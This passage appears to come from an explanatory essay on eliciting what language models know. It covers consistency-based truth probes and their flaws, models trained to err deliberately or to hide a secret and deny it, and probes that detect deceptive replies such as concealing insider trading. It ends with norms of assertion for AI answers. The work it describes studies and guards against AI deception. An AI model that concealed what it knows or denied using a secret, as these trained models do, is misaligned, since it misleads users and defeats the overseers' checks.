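For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and record the model's activations for both. From each "Yes" text's activations they subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts, and they do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe might only detect which word a text ends with. The probe then gives a probability *p*⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and a probability *p*⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity, averaged over all the questions,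 as small as possible:

*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The part before the plus sign is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to give 0.5 every time. The part after the plus sign prevents this, because it is small only if at least one probability is close to zero. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, for example, *L* is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, *L* is 0.25.

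Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Most of the models were robust to this, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe scored 83.8% on the same model. In that case, the information seems to have survived in the activations while the outputs got worse.

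But a probe can make *L* small without detecting truth. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 whenever the question has an even number of words, and does the reverse for all other questions. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so *L* is 0. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can pass this test. In its experiments, the method also picked up prominent features other than truth, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt.

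A simple probe can still pick up features other than truth if the activations make them easy to read. A defender can reply that it can find only such features, which probably excludes the number of words in a question. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, that between "Yes" and "No". The method then relies on truth being the next most prominent difference, which it may not be.

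A harder problem, which also arises with the human simulator, is to distinguish what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would believe. A flat-earther's opinions about geography can be as consistent under negation as a geographer's, so consistency can't show whose opinions a probe has found.

### Models with known secrets

Researchers can test such methods more fairly on models they have trained to hide something. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes trained on correct answers could usually still read the right answer from the middle layers, often even for questions harder than those they were trained on. This is encouraging for the vault, where people can provide answers only for easy cases. But these models had already learned the facts before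 they were trained to make mistakes. A model that learned to deceive during its main training might not keep the right answer in such a readable form.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception directly and tested them on a Llama model in situations such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, a probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. Such a probe can flag a deceptive reply without identifying the truth, so it detects something other than knowledge.

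Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, also in 2025, trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model assumed the user was a woman and gave advice to match, but wouldn't say so when asked. In most of their tests, the best way to extract the secret was to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, which doesn't require looking at its activations. Villuri and colleagues' results with output probabilities support the same caution. Still, Cywiński's models fit Christiano and colleagues' list better than a model whose activations merely contain a fact, because the secret demonstrably affects what they write.

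### Should a model say only what it knows?

Many philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know, a rule called the *knowledge norm of assertion*. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, observes that "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any flat statement, even if the speaker never claimed to know. It also sounds wrong to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is", or to tell a friend flatly that her lottery ticket lost when the only evidence is the odds.

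One rival norm requires only that a statement be true, and another requires only that the speaker believe it. The table shows how all three norms apply to answers a model might give, assuming the model has beliefs.

| What the model does | Say only what is true | Say only what you believe | Say only what you know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls that Canberra is the capital and says so | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
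| Believes that the capital is Sydney and says so | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Believes that the capital is Sydney but says "Canberra" to mislead | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Correctly concludes from Ingrid Söderlund's name alone that she was born in Sweden, and says so | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

Only the knowledge norm forbids the model from answering "Sweden" without qualification when all it has to go on is the surname Söderlund. That restriction seems right from the user's point of view, because she can't tell that the answer is based only on a surname, and she may stop looking.

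The best-known objection to the knowledge norm comes from Jennifer Lackey's story of Stella, a creationist teacher. Stella doesn't know what she tells her pupils about evolution, because she doesn't believe it, but she seems to be doing what a teacher should. Lackey concludes that speakers should say what it is reasonable for them to believe, whether or not they believe it. The objection matters more for language models, because if models have no beliefs and knowledge requires belief, the knowledge norm forbids them to tell anyone that Canberra is the capital of Australia. One could answer that a system without beliefs doesn't assert anything, so the norm doesn't apply to it, but then developers can't use the norm to decide what such a system should write.

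The knowledge norm is also hard to enforce. A model can follow it only as far as it can recognise what it knows, and an examiner would have to check both whether a statement is true and whether the model was just lucky. The rule against negligent falsehoods is easier to apply, because the examiner has to judge only what is true and what current systems could have recognised. But it covers only false statements, so it permits every lucky guess.

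A practical compromise is to let models give answers they don't know to be correct, provided that they explain their reasoning. If a user asks where a woman was born, "Probably Sweden, judging by her surname" claims no more than the model has grounds for, and it shows the user that they still need to look for a record of the birth.
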